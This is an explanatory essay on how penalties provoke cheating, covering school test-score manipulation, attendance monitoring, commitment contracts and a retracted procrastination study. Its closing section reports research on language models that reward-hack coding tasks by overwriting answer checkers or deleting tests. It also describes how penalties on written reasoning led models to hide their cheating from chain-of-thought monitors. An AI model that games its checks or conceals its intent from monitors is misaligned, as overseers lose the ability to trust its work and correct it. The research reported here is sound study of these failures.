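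Senior officials could see from the data that attendance was still poor. The head of the programme reprimanded the sub-district officers by video link three times, and they apologised and promised to do better, but attendance didn't change in the following days. The state eventually decided not to expand the system because officials at every level were unwilling or unable to enforce the penalties.

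Attendance apps have since made this kind of monitoring much cheaper, but someone still has to check what they collect. In Muzaffarpur, a district in the northern state of Bihar, an internal inquiry found teachers using an app to register as present while they were elsewhere, according to Patna Press' *Bihar Teacher Attendance Scam* (2025). Some had uploaded the same photograph for up to ten days. Seva Mandir's teachers would have found this harder, because their photographs had to include at least eight pupils and Seva Mandir used the photographs to calculate each teacher's pay.

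Karnataka also tried again in June 2026, when it told all its employees to register by 10 each morning through a location-based app called Kartavya (Manjula, Kannada Prabha, 2026). In October it added a night-time check, beginning with a pilot for all doctors at sub-district hospitals and primary health centres (*Karnataka Introduces Night-Time Attendance System for Govt Staff via Mobile App*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Doctors away from their posts without permission may face disciplinary action (*Karnataka introduces night-time attendance system for govt staff via mobile app*, Hindustan Times, 2026). The state is starting with doctors, whose overall attendance the thumbprint readers did not measurably improve, and is using a kind of threat it hardly ever carried out last time.

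## Schools penalised for low test scores

Seva Mandir paid its teachers by attendance, so their pupils' test results could serve as an independent check. American school systems instead penalised schools for low scores. A school can raise its scores by teaching more, teaching only what the test covers, changing which pupils take it, or altering their answers. The published results look much the same in every case, so researchers have compared them with scores on tests that carried no penalties.

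### What depended on the scores

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and maths, mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was getting on. The district then began attaching penalties to it. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades, roughly 8, 11 and 13 years old, had to reach a minimum score in both subjects. Those who fell short went to a six-week summer school and retook the test, and most who failed again repeated the year. The economist Brian Jacob reports in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* that the district held back about 20% of third-graders and 10 to 15% of sixth- and eighth-graders in the autumn of 1997.

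A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If it didn't improve, the district could dismiss or reassign its staff. The district put 71 elementary schools on probation in 1996–97. It didn't carry out the threat at any of them before 2000, but their teachers said they were extremely worried about their jobs.

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, spread similar penalties across the country. States had to test pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade, and at least once in high school. They also had to judge whether each school was making "adequate yearly progress" towards having every pupil proficient by 2014. Groups such as ethnic minorities were judged separately, so a school with a good average could still fall short.

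Slightly more than half of public schools received federal aid for poor pupils, and those that kept falling short faced increasingly severe sanctions. They first had to let pupils transfer to other schools, and could later have their staff replaced or be completely reorganised. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, explain that such laws hold schools responsible for results because parents and voters can't easily observe how well teachers teach.

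### More teaching and narrower teaching

Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply in Chicago after 1996. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends and the mix of pupils would have predicted, and reading scores were about 0.2 higher. Scores stayed roughly level in other Midwestern cities without such penalties, so a national improvement probably doesn't explain Chicago's rise.

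Chicago pupils also took a state test that had no direct consequences for them or their schools. The city had been catching up with other Illinois districts on this test before 1996. Third- and sixth-graders continued that trend, while eighth-graders improved somewhat beyond it, mainly in reading. Researchers use the term "score inflation" when gains on a high-stakes test outpace those on a low-stakes one. Dee and Jacob report that Jacob's full study, published in 2005, found no similar gains among younger pupils on the state test.

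Jacob was reluctant to conclude that the gains on the Iowa test were false. The state test put more weight on problem-solving, so pupils could have learned things it hardly measured. They may also have stopped trying on the state test because it no longer mattered. Low-stakes tests are generally difficult to use as an independent check, because removing the penalty removes a reason to make an effort as well as the reason to cheat.

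The answers to individual questions suggest that maths teaching became narrower. The share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points in both computation and number concepts, which had considerable weight in the Iowa test, and by 4.3 points in problem-solving. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, which raised scores because the test had no penalty for wrong answers, but Jacob calculated that guessing explained only a small part of the improvement.

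A teacher who spends an extra month on fractions because the test is full of them breaks no rule and hides nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it is common. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different tests.

Schools could also change whose scores counted. Chicago left many pupils in special education out of its official results, and schools placed more pupils in special education after 1996, though the increase too explained only a small part of the gains. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) cites studies finding that schools elsewhere were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing, and that some tried to feed pupils more calories on test days.

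A pass mark also gives schools a reason to concentrate on the pupils just below it. After No Child Left Behind took effect, Chicago pupils near the pass mark improved, while the weakest did no better or did worse, according to a 2010 study by Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach.

### A national test without penalties

The best evidence that the penalties also produced real learning comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each state. Schools faced no penalties for low scores on it, and it covers a broad range of skills, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it.

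No Child Left Behind applied to every state at once, so there were no unaffected states for comparison. But about half the states already had similar penalties, so the law changed much less for them. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) used these states as a comparison group. It measured how far each state's scores departed from their earlier trend after 2002, and tested whether they departed further in states where the penalties were new.

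By 2007, the law had raised fourth-graders' maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations in states with no earlier penalties, compared with states that had introduced them in 1997. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The estimate for eighth-graders was less than half as large and could be due to chance, although low-achieving pupils seemed to gain more. Reading scores did not reliably improve, even though schools had shifted teaching time away from science and social studies, mostly to reading.

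The fourth-graders' gains don't look like the result of narrow preparation. Scores rose in all five areas of maths that the test covers. They also rose among both the weakest and the strongest pupils, which would be unlikely if schools across the country were neglecting everyone far from the pass mark. Science scores did not measurably fall.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the threat of sanctions. School districts also spent nearly $600 more per pupil because of the law, and the extra money may have helped.

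States could also game the law, because they set their own pass marks. States new to penalties appear to have lowered their pass marks for fourth-grade maths by 8 to 10 points on the national test's scale between 2003 and 2007, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility that they didn't change. Making a state test easier to pass would make the state's own results look better without affecting its scores on the national test.

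### How to find altered answers

Of the ways a school can respond to penalties for low scores, altering pupils' answers is the furthest from teaching, and it works only if nobody finds out. Chicago's testing procedures made it easy. Schools received the tests a week or two early, third-grade teachers could test their own pupils, and staff "cleaned" the answer sheets afterwards by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

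Jacob and Levitt had a record of every answer that pupils gave between 1993 and 2000, but they couldn't examine the sheets for erasures. They looked for classrooms that showed two signs of cheating at once.

One sign was a large gain in scores followed by a small gain or a fall, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's gain against the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and then followed the same pupils into the next year:

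score fluctuation = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

If a class ranks at 0.95 for gains this year and its pupils rank at 0.05 the next, its fluctuation is 0.95² + (1 − 0.05)², or about 1.8 out of a possible 2. If a gifted teacher's pupils rank at 0.95 and then make an average gain, which ranks at 0.5, the figure is only about 1.15.

The other sign was an unlikely pattern of answers. The table shows two invented classes that took the same ten-question test. Capital letters are right answers and small letters are wrong ones.

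| | Questions 1–6 (easier) | Questions 7–10 (harder) | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answers* | C A D B D A | C B D A | |
| **Class 1** | | | |
| Ana | C A D B a A | b B a c | 6 |
| Ben | C A b B D c | C a b d | 5 |
| Carla | C A D B D A | d c D b | 7 |
| Dev | C d D B c A | a B c b | 5 |
| Ella | C A D a D b | C d b c | 5 |
| **Class 2** | | | |
| Farid | C b D a c d | C B D A | 6 |
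| Grace | a A c B a b | C B D A | 6 |
| Hugo | C d b a D c | C B D A | 6 |
| Iris | C A b d a b | C B D A | 6 |
| Jon | C A D c b A | d a b c | 4 |

Both classes average 5.6 right answers, but four pupils in the second class gave identical answers to the four hardest questions after getting most of the easier ones wrong.

Suppose pupils like these usually have an 80% chance of getting each easier question right and a 30% chance on each harder one. The chance that one pupil gets all four harder questions right is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The chance that four particular pupils all do so independently is about 1 in 230 million. The longest match in the first class is between Ana and Carla, who had about a 17% chance of both getting the first four questions right.

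The real odds for the second class would be less extreme, because pupils who share a teacher tend to know the same things. A computer that searches every combination of pupils and questions will also find some unlikely match in any class. Jacob and Levitt therefore used these probabilities only to rank classrooms.

They also compared each pupil with others who had the same total score. For each question, they took the difference between the pupil's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the share of those other pupils who got it right, then squared the differences and added them up. Ana and Farid both have six right answers, but with the percentages above, the sum is 1.6 for Ana and 4.6 for Farid. Two other measures captured how similar the answers in a class were overall and whether the similarity was concentrated on a few questions.

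Either sign can have an innocent cause. A good teacher can produce a large gain, for example, and students who have just studied fractions may all get the fractions questions right. Across most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated, but the share with large score fluctuations rose sharply among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt counted this excess as cheating.

They estimated that teachers or other staff altered answers on at least one part of the test in 4 to 5% of classrooms each year. The true share was probably higher. When they simulated a teacher who corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, their method detected the changes only 4% of the time. They also didn't count classrooms where teachers apparently filled in the blanks at the end of the test with the same letter for almost every pupil, which many people would consider cheating.

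Even so, altered answers can't explain much of Chicago's improvement. If 5% of classrooms had each inflated their scores by a full year's progress, the city's average would have risen by only a twentieth of a year's progress. The actual rise in maths was about a quarter of a year's progress.

### Testing the same pupils again

In 2002 Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, let the economists Jacob and Levitt choose classrooms for a retest. Specially trained district staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the test three or four weeks after the first, and kept the answer sheets under close guard (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The retest was an independent check on both the teachers and the statistical method. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale in the table.

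| Type of classroom | Reading gain over the year, first test | Change on reading retest | Change on maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | +28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | +16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Large gain without suspicious answers | +20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | +14.5 | −2.3 | |

The most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's progress in reading when they were retested within a month. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept nearly all of them. Pupils knew that the retest didn't count, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second attempt, but both explanations apply equally to the two groups, so they don't account for the difference.

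The classrooms with suspicious answers but no large gain probably had weak teachers who cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned. On the retest, those pupils showed only about half a normal year's progress.

Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted which scores would fall much better than blocks of identical answers, which were the most striking pattern but not an especially good predictor. The method also seems to have missed some cheats. Scores fell by 6.8 points in four classrooms that anonymous callers had reported but the method had not flagged, though four classrooms are too few to prove much.

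The district investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest falls. It eventually fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

### Which teachers cheated

Chicago introduced two policies that penalised low test scores, putting schools on probation and making pupils repeat a year. In classrooms with weak pupils, these raised the chance of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively. Together they would have about doubled the usual rate of 1.1%. Cheating did not change significantly in classrooms with strong pupils, where penalties were unlikely under either policy.

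Teachers also seem to have targeted their cheating where it would help. They altered fewer answers for pupils whose scores didn't count. They cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who were close enough to the national norm for a few extra marks to help the school avoid probation.

Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who tested their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less common in classrooms that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to work with two different sets of correct answers.

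Before the retests, Chicago penalised schools for low scores but almost never checked whether high scores were real, so a teacher who cheated had very little to fear. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating. They estimated that about 200 classrooms cheated each year, which implies a chance of punishment of roughly 1 in 2,000.

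### How threats travelled down in Atlanta

In Atlanta's school district, several layers of managers could lose their jobs over low scores. In 2011, investigators appointed by Georgia's governor reported finding cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed.

The superintendent, Beverly Hall, set targets for every school and warned principals that she would replace them if their schools missed them. Principals threatened teachers with poor evaluations, and one made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting. The investigators found that managers had retaliated against people who reported cheating. Hall denied any part in the cheating and died in 2015 without standing trial.

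Principals were supposed to prevent cheating, but they needed high scores as much as the teachers did. The nurses' supervisors in Udaipur had undermined a rule because the nurses resented it, whereas in Atlanta pressure from above gave managers a reason to punish employees for being honest.

### New York teachers who graded their own pupils

Teachers may also alter scores when their own jobs are not at risk. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff showed this in a 2019 study of the Regents exams, which pupils in New York have to pass to graduate from high school. Teachers graded these exams at their own schools and had some discretion in scoring the written answers.

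Normally, about as many pupils score just below a pass mark as just above it. In New York City, far too many landed exactly on the pass mark and too few fell a point or two short. Teachers had raised an estimated 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below it.

Neither the penalties for schools nor a bonus scheme for teachers explained the pattern. Teachers seem mainly to have wanted to keep their pupils from failing. They were still getting around a penalty, but one that their pupils would have faced.

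New York greatly reduced score manipulation without threatening anyone. Schools had routinely regraded maths and science exams that fell just short of a pass. Manipulation dropped sharply when the state banned this in 2011, and it almost disappeared after the city stopped teachers from grading their own school's exams.

When teachers raised a pupil's score out of generosity, the pupil became about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. Some of the stronger pupils might have learned the basics better if they had failed and had to retake the exam.

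## People who set penalties for themselves

In a commitment contract, a person agrees to lose money if they miss a goal they set for themselves, such as exercising or quitting smoking. These contracts appeal to people who keep putting off something they want in the long run. Someone who chose the penalty has less reason to cheat than a nurse who resents a time stamp, because cheating defeats their own purpose. But cheating is often easier, because the person who would pay the penalty may also be the one reporting the results.

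### How Beeminder works

Beeminder is an online service that charges its users when they fall behind on goals they set. A user who wants to go to the gym three times a week enters a 1 after each visit. Beeminder plots the total against a line that rises by three a week, and the user owes money if the total is below the line at the deadline.

The first miss is normally free, and the charge rises with each further miss. *Pledge Short-Circuiting* (dreeves, 2012), a post on the company's blog, listed the steps as $5, $10, $30, $90, $270, $810 and $2,430. A user who misses five times and lets the charge rise each time pays nothing, then $5, $10, $30 and $90, or $135 in total. Users can also cap the charge.

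Beeminder users can make a goal easier, lower the charge or quit, but the change takes a week to take effect. Beeminder's *What is the akrasia horizon?* explains this delay, which is named after a Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. The delay prevents users from canceling tonight's workout because they dread it, while still letting them quit a goal they have decided was a mistake.

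After a miss, Beeminder emails the user and waits 24 hours before taking the money. According to Beeminder's *What happens when I derail?*, a user can reply that a technical error caused the miss or that it was otherwise not legitimate, and staff will correct it. The nurses in Udaipur escaped their penalties through excuses like these. Users who don't trust themselves with excuses can give up the right to appeal by turning on "No-Excuses Mode".

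### Why a user might not lie

A Beeminder user who hasn't been to the gym by late evening can lose $30 or type a 1 to record a visit that didn't happen. The false entry takes a few seconds, and nobody at Beeminder can tell it from a true one. Under the payoff model of the insurance clerks, every user should therefore lie, and the charge should have no effect.

Beeminder says the second most puzzling thing about its service to outsiders is that users don't lie, and it gives several reasons why they don't. They take pride in their graphs and would rather pay occasionally than spoil them. Many connect a fitness tracker or a scale that sends the data automatically. Some show their graphs to friends, so a false entry would deceive the friends too. Users also know that if they cheat on a contract once, they will find it harder to take seriously again.

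To add the last reason to the model, suppose a user expects the contract to be worth $200 over the coming year and thinks a single lie has a one in four chance of ruining it. A lie then costs $50 on average, so with these invented numbers the user is honest when the charge is $30 but has a reason to cheat once it reaches $90.

Beeminder's *Can't you just lie about your data?* advises users to lower the charge if it has risen so high that they feel tempted to cheat. It also recommends automatic data collection, a partner company whose staff verify that a task is done, and scheduled breaks for problems such as a broken foot. These measures make lying harder or less tempting, which is roughly what Sanchirico recommended for courts. None of them penalizes false data.

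The page also appeals to conscience by asking users to call fake data lying and cheating, even to themselves, rather than "dummy data". Among the children who peeked at a toy, an appeal to do the right thing stopped working once the experimenter added a threat. Beeminder also combines an appeal with a threat, but its users are adults who asked for the threat.

Beeminder keeps the money that users forfeit, so it has a commercial interest in their honesty and in telling new customers that the system works. It says that anyone inclined to cheat would have "walked away" before signing up. If so, its users are unusually honest, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if an employer imposed the same rules. Some users evidently do cheat, since the company has published several posts for them. Beeminder can't tell from its records how many, because a successful liar's graph looks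 like that of someone who met the goal.

### Smokers who put down a deposit

To find out whether commitment contracts change behaviour, researchers need a measure that doesn't rely on participants' own reports. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) used urine tests in a trial with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao.

A local bank offered a contract to 781 of the smokers, chosen at random. Those who signed put at least 50 pesos, about $1, into an account and could add more but not withdraw anything for six months. They were then due to take a test for traces of nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't take the test. A collector visited most of them weekly for further deposits, and by the end they had an average of about 550 pesos at stake, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

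Only 83 people signed, or 11% of those who received the offer. The table shows their results on the six-month test and on another test six months later.

| | Passed at 12 months | Did not pass at 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at 6 months | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Did not pass at 6 months | 7 | 47 | 54 |
| Total | 21 | 62 | 83 |

Smokers could game the six-month test because the bank arranged it up to four weeks ahead, and they could pass by not smoking for as little as a few days. The second test was a surprise, with only a day or two's notice. No deposit depended on it, and everyone received the same 30 pesos for taking part, so it was an independent check on the first.

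About half of those who passed the first test did not pass the second. Some may have stopped smoking just long enough to recover their deposits. Others may have sincerely quit and then relapsed, or may have been impossible to find. One woman told interviewers that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist free cigarettes at the bar where she worked. She began smoking again soon after a year had passed.

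Comparing everyone who received the offer with the control group helps separate gaming from real change. At six months, people offered a contract were 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to pass, depending on how the researchers treated missing tests. At 12 months, the range was 3.4 to 5.7 points, and about 9 to 15% of the control group passed. If signers had mostly gamed the first test, the difference should have shrunk on the second.

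However, the 12-month estimate is probably too high. Only 21 of the 781 people offered a contract (2.7%) both signed it and passed the surprise test. Even if all 21 would otherwise have kept smoking, the contracts could account for only 2.7 percentage points. The rest must come from chance, or from people who turned down the contract but quit because of the offer. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from just below zero to about 7 points.

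In the largest round of the trial, the bank also failed to find about 36% of participants for the surprise test, though the share was similar in every group. Karlan was president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

### Gym members who gave up a sure $80

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym a set number of times in the next four weeks. Those who chose the second option risked losing the money and gained only a stronger reason to exercise. For a target of 8 visits, 64% chose that option, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

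These rates are far higher than the smokers' 11%, probably in part because the $80 came from the researchers. Carrera and colleagues found that people generally sign up less often when they have to risk their own money.

The researchers gave some members the 12-visit contract at random, whether or not they had wanted it. The contract added about 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and about 4 for those who had not. Members without any incentive averaged 7.2 visits. Even so, 35% of the members who had wanted the contract missed the target and lost the $80.

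The gym recorded visits by membership card, so a member could have swiped in and gone straight home. That would have saved little effort, because the member had already made the trip. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring members to swipe out at least ten minutes after swiping in. Visit patterns didn't change, and most visits lasted much longer than ten minutes, so few members seem to have cheated this way.

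The contracts were less successful at reaching the people who needed them. The researchers also offered members $80 on the condition that they visited the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27 to 34% accepted. People who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other, which suggests that many hadn't thought carefully about either. When the researchers told members that people at the gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer accepted contracts to go more often.

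Carrera and colleagues estimated that the contracts left the average signer worse off by the equivalent of $8 to $19. Many signers lost the money, and others put off exercise and then crammed in visits near the end. This estimate depends on a model of how much members value exercise, so it is less certain than the attendance figures. A 2024 reanalysis by Brodeur confirmed the study's main results.

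Open failure is common in other trials too. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* describes a savings contract that 55% of signers defaulted on, losing one or two days' wages, although people offered contracts saved more on average. These trials show that a penalty people choose can change what they do. They don't show how often people would lie if they could, since smokers, for example, had to pass a urine test rather than report their own results.

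### A famous study that is no longer safe to cite

The journal that published a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch retracted it on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The paper had reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, and that these improved their work, though less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. Many courses on self-control have assigned it, and Giné and colleagues cited it as related evidence.

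In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the original study's proofreading experiment with 124 people. About 90% of those who could set binding deadlines did so. But neither these deadlines nor imposed ones made a detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned.

In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined data files that Hyndman had received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In the group with only a final deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had corrected exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts. People's scores on one text were barely related to their scores on the others, whereas in the replication they were closely related. Evenly spaced deadlines also almost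 doubled the number of corrections, an implausibly large effect.

The paper's other main study compared students' grades. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), the same researchers found that someone had altered the final grades of 13 of the 49 students who set their own deadlines. Twelve of the changes favoured the paper's hypothesis. The original grades reproduced a result in an earlier draft, while the altered ones matched the published paper, which added an analysis that a reviewer had requested.

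Wertenbroch, who said he never had access to the data, called the evidence of tampering convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not explain them from his records and memory. Beeminder's founder, who was still defending the study two years earlier, now points readers of the company's blog to other research.

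Wertenbroch argues that one finding still holds despite the retraction, because the replication and other studies also show that people will impose costly limits on themselves. That finding doesn't show whether the limits help. The gym members who signed up to exercise less are another reason not to treat a signature as proof that someone needs or understands the contract.

### Not looking

A person can also avoid bad news about a goal without lying, by not checking their progress. *'The Ostrich Problem'* (Webb, Chang and Benn, 2013) reviews research on people who intentionally avoid or reject information about their progress. It cites a British survey in which only 10% of people who worried daily about their finances checked them at least once a month. One person with diabetes stopped using a blood glucose meter because it was "telling me I'm being bad".

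Someone who stops stepping on the scale is both the monitor and the person being monitored. In the other cases, the person who broke the rule knew the truth and hid it from a monitor, but here nobody collects the information. Webb and colleagues explain this as a conflict between wanting accurate information in order to improve and wanting to think well of oneself. The second motive can be stronger when people expect bad news.

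People may fail to check because they are busy or don't own a scale, so experiments provide better evidence of avoidance. In a 1979 experiment, researchers led some participants to believe they had done badly on a set of anagrams. These participants were then less likely to choose further anagrams that would reveal their ability.

Avoiding information about one's progress can also make a goal harder to reach. In a 1986 experiment, women on diets ate fewer chocolates when they had to leave the wrappers on the table than when they put them in a bin. But Webb and colleagues also describe cases in which seeing one's progress accurately may do harm. Beginners, for example, prefer to hear about their successes, apparently because it keeps them motivated.

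There is a hint of the same behaviour in the smoking trial. For the six-month test in the largest round, the bank found only 53% of the people who had signed a contract, compared with 73% of those who had turned one down. At the surprise test, when no deposit was at stake, it found 80% of the signers and 63% of the others. Signers who expected to fail the six-month test had little reason to turn up, because they would lose their deposits either way and were not paid to take it. Staying away may therefore have been a sensible choice rather than an attempt to avoid the result.

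Of the signers who failed, 89% had missed three deposits in a row and so lost the collector's weekly visits, compared with 14% of those who passed. Stopping regular deposits limited what signers stood to lose, but it also removed a reminder of the goal.

Some writers on self-improvement also apply the idea to thoughts. Suppose someone spends an afternoon on the internet instead of working, and then feels like a bad person. Starting work would eventually relieve the feeling, but imagining a more disciplined tomorrow relieves it at once. The person would learn, through negative reinforcement, to make resolutions instead of working. Self-criticism could also become a habit if it makes the person feel that they have already made up for the lapse.

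Binge-watching could work in a similar way. Remembering an unfinished tax return is unpleasant, and an absorbing series is a distraction from it. After several episodes, the tax return is more urgent and thinking about it feels worse, so the viewer has more reason to start another. The viewer avoids feeling bad by not thinking about the task, rather than by creating a false sense of success, as someone who enters fake data might.

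These accounts come from introspection and individual stories, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiments. The mechanism is plausible, because animals do learn to do whatever ends an unpleasant event. But some versions claim that punishing yourself can't reduce the behaviour you punish, which doesn't follow. Laboratory punishment often suppresses behaviour, and contracts got people to go to the gym. To test the argument, researchers would have to measure whether harsher self-criticism leads people to think about a task less and then to do less of it.

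The blogger henryaj, in *Don't torture your future self*, raises a related objection to Beeminder. People who put off their taxes usually face a late-filing penalty already, and if that hasn't worked, another charge may only make the task more unpleasant. He suggests that people spend the money on an accountant, or find exercise they enjoy. This argument also rests on personal experience, and the gym trial is evidence against its strongest form, since even members who hadn't wanted the contract exercised more.

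Beeminder users can't avoid a penalty by entering no data, because they then fall behind and pay. As henryaj notes, this applies even to goals such as eating fewer sweets, where an empty record might otherwise look like success. In Udaipur, by contrast, a nurse with a broken machine could not record attendance and faced no penalty. But Beeminder's charge gives users a reason to enter a number whether or not it is true, and where no device supplies the data, making one up is still the easiest way to avoid paying.

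## Language models penalised for detected cheating

Experiments on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, can isolate the effect of a penalty better than most studies of people. Researchers can train two copies of a model from the same starting point and penalise only one, whereas they can't put the same smoker through the same six months both with and without a deposit at stake. They can also hold back some tests from the training and use them as an independent check. However, many of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks.

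### How a penalty enters the training

A language model writes text one short piece at a time. The text it tends to write depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and a grader, usually another program, scores each one. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) had their models make eight attempts at each task and repeated the adjustment 800 times for coding problems.

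The direction and strength of the push on each attempt come from a subtraction:

push = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Coding suits this method because a computer can test the answers automatically. But the tests are only a measure of the real task, which is to write a program that works. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE* that a model can pass by fixing its code or by deleting the test that exposes the bug. It can also write a program that only prints the expected answers to the examples, which, like deleting the test, is reward hacking.

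Training can make such shortcuts very common. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, could earn its reward by solving programming puzzles or by overwriting the function that checked its answers. In every run the researchers observed, it learned to overwrite the function after roughly 80 to 100 rounds of training, and it ended up doing so 79% of the time.

To discourage cheating, developers can have a monitor look for it and lower the score of any attempt the monitor flags. Some withhold the reward, while others subtract from it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) took off half a point for each listed fault that a second model found in a response.

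The table uses four invented attempts at one coding problem to show which behaviour the reward encourages during training. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests, but no reward if the monitor detects cheating.

| Attempt | Score without monitor | Push | Score with monitor | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
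| Cheats, and the monitor notices | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cheats, and the monitor misses it | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |

The penalty makes training discourage the detected cheat, as the developer wanted. But it also doubles the push towards the undetected cheat, which is now encouraged as much as the honest solution. If the problem were too hard to solve honestly, only the undetected cheat would score. Its push would rise to +0.75, and the other three attempts would each get −0.25. This learning process underlies the prediction of Hochberg's payoff model that concealment will spread mainly on tasks the language model can't solve.

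### When the reasoning stops mentioning the cheating

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have a monitor read it, because a model that cheats has often written down its plan first.

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model, which read its reasoning, flagged cheating. According to Hochberg's summary of the results, after limited training the model was more capable and better behaved than one trained without the penalty. After much longer training it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intention to cheat.

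The researchers could see this because they assessed the cheating separately from the monitor. A developer with only the monitor would have seen steady improvement. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning and accept somewhat worse performance. They called this loss of performance a "monitorability tax".

Google came across a similar case by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had also been acting on the model's written reasoning. This was a small run and "not part of any production model", according to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, so it did not produce Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google measured three things over the course of the run:

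| What Google counted | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | 61% fewer |
| Features of the solutions that are typical of hacking | 26% more |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes. The third is a share of the hacks, not of all attempts, so it could rise even if hacking became rarer. The second figure, however, suggests that hacking became more common. If the number of hacks grew as much as those typical features did, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

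On the same assumption, the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80. The number of words about hacking fell much further, so the model may also have written less about each hack it still mentioned. A monitor that counted those words would have recorded a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse.

Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One pair of small runs can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

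Other accidents have been harder to interpret. OpenAI discovered that, contrary to its own policy, it had graded the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that this had made their reasoning less useful to monitors, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* accepts that the evidence excludes a very large effect, but argues that the reasoning could have influenced the grader too weakly for OpenAI to notice and still strongly enough to do serious damage.

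Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed.

A model's reasoning can also fail to mention cheating when no monitor has ever penalised that reasoning. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on flawed rewards without penalising their reasoning. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went only to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, the trained models followed the flawed reward in 87% of their answers, and a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases.

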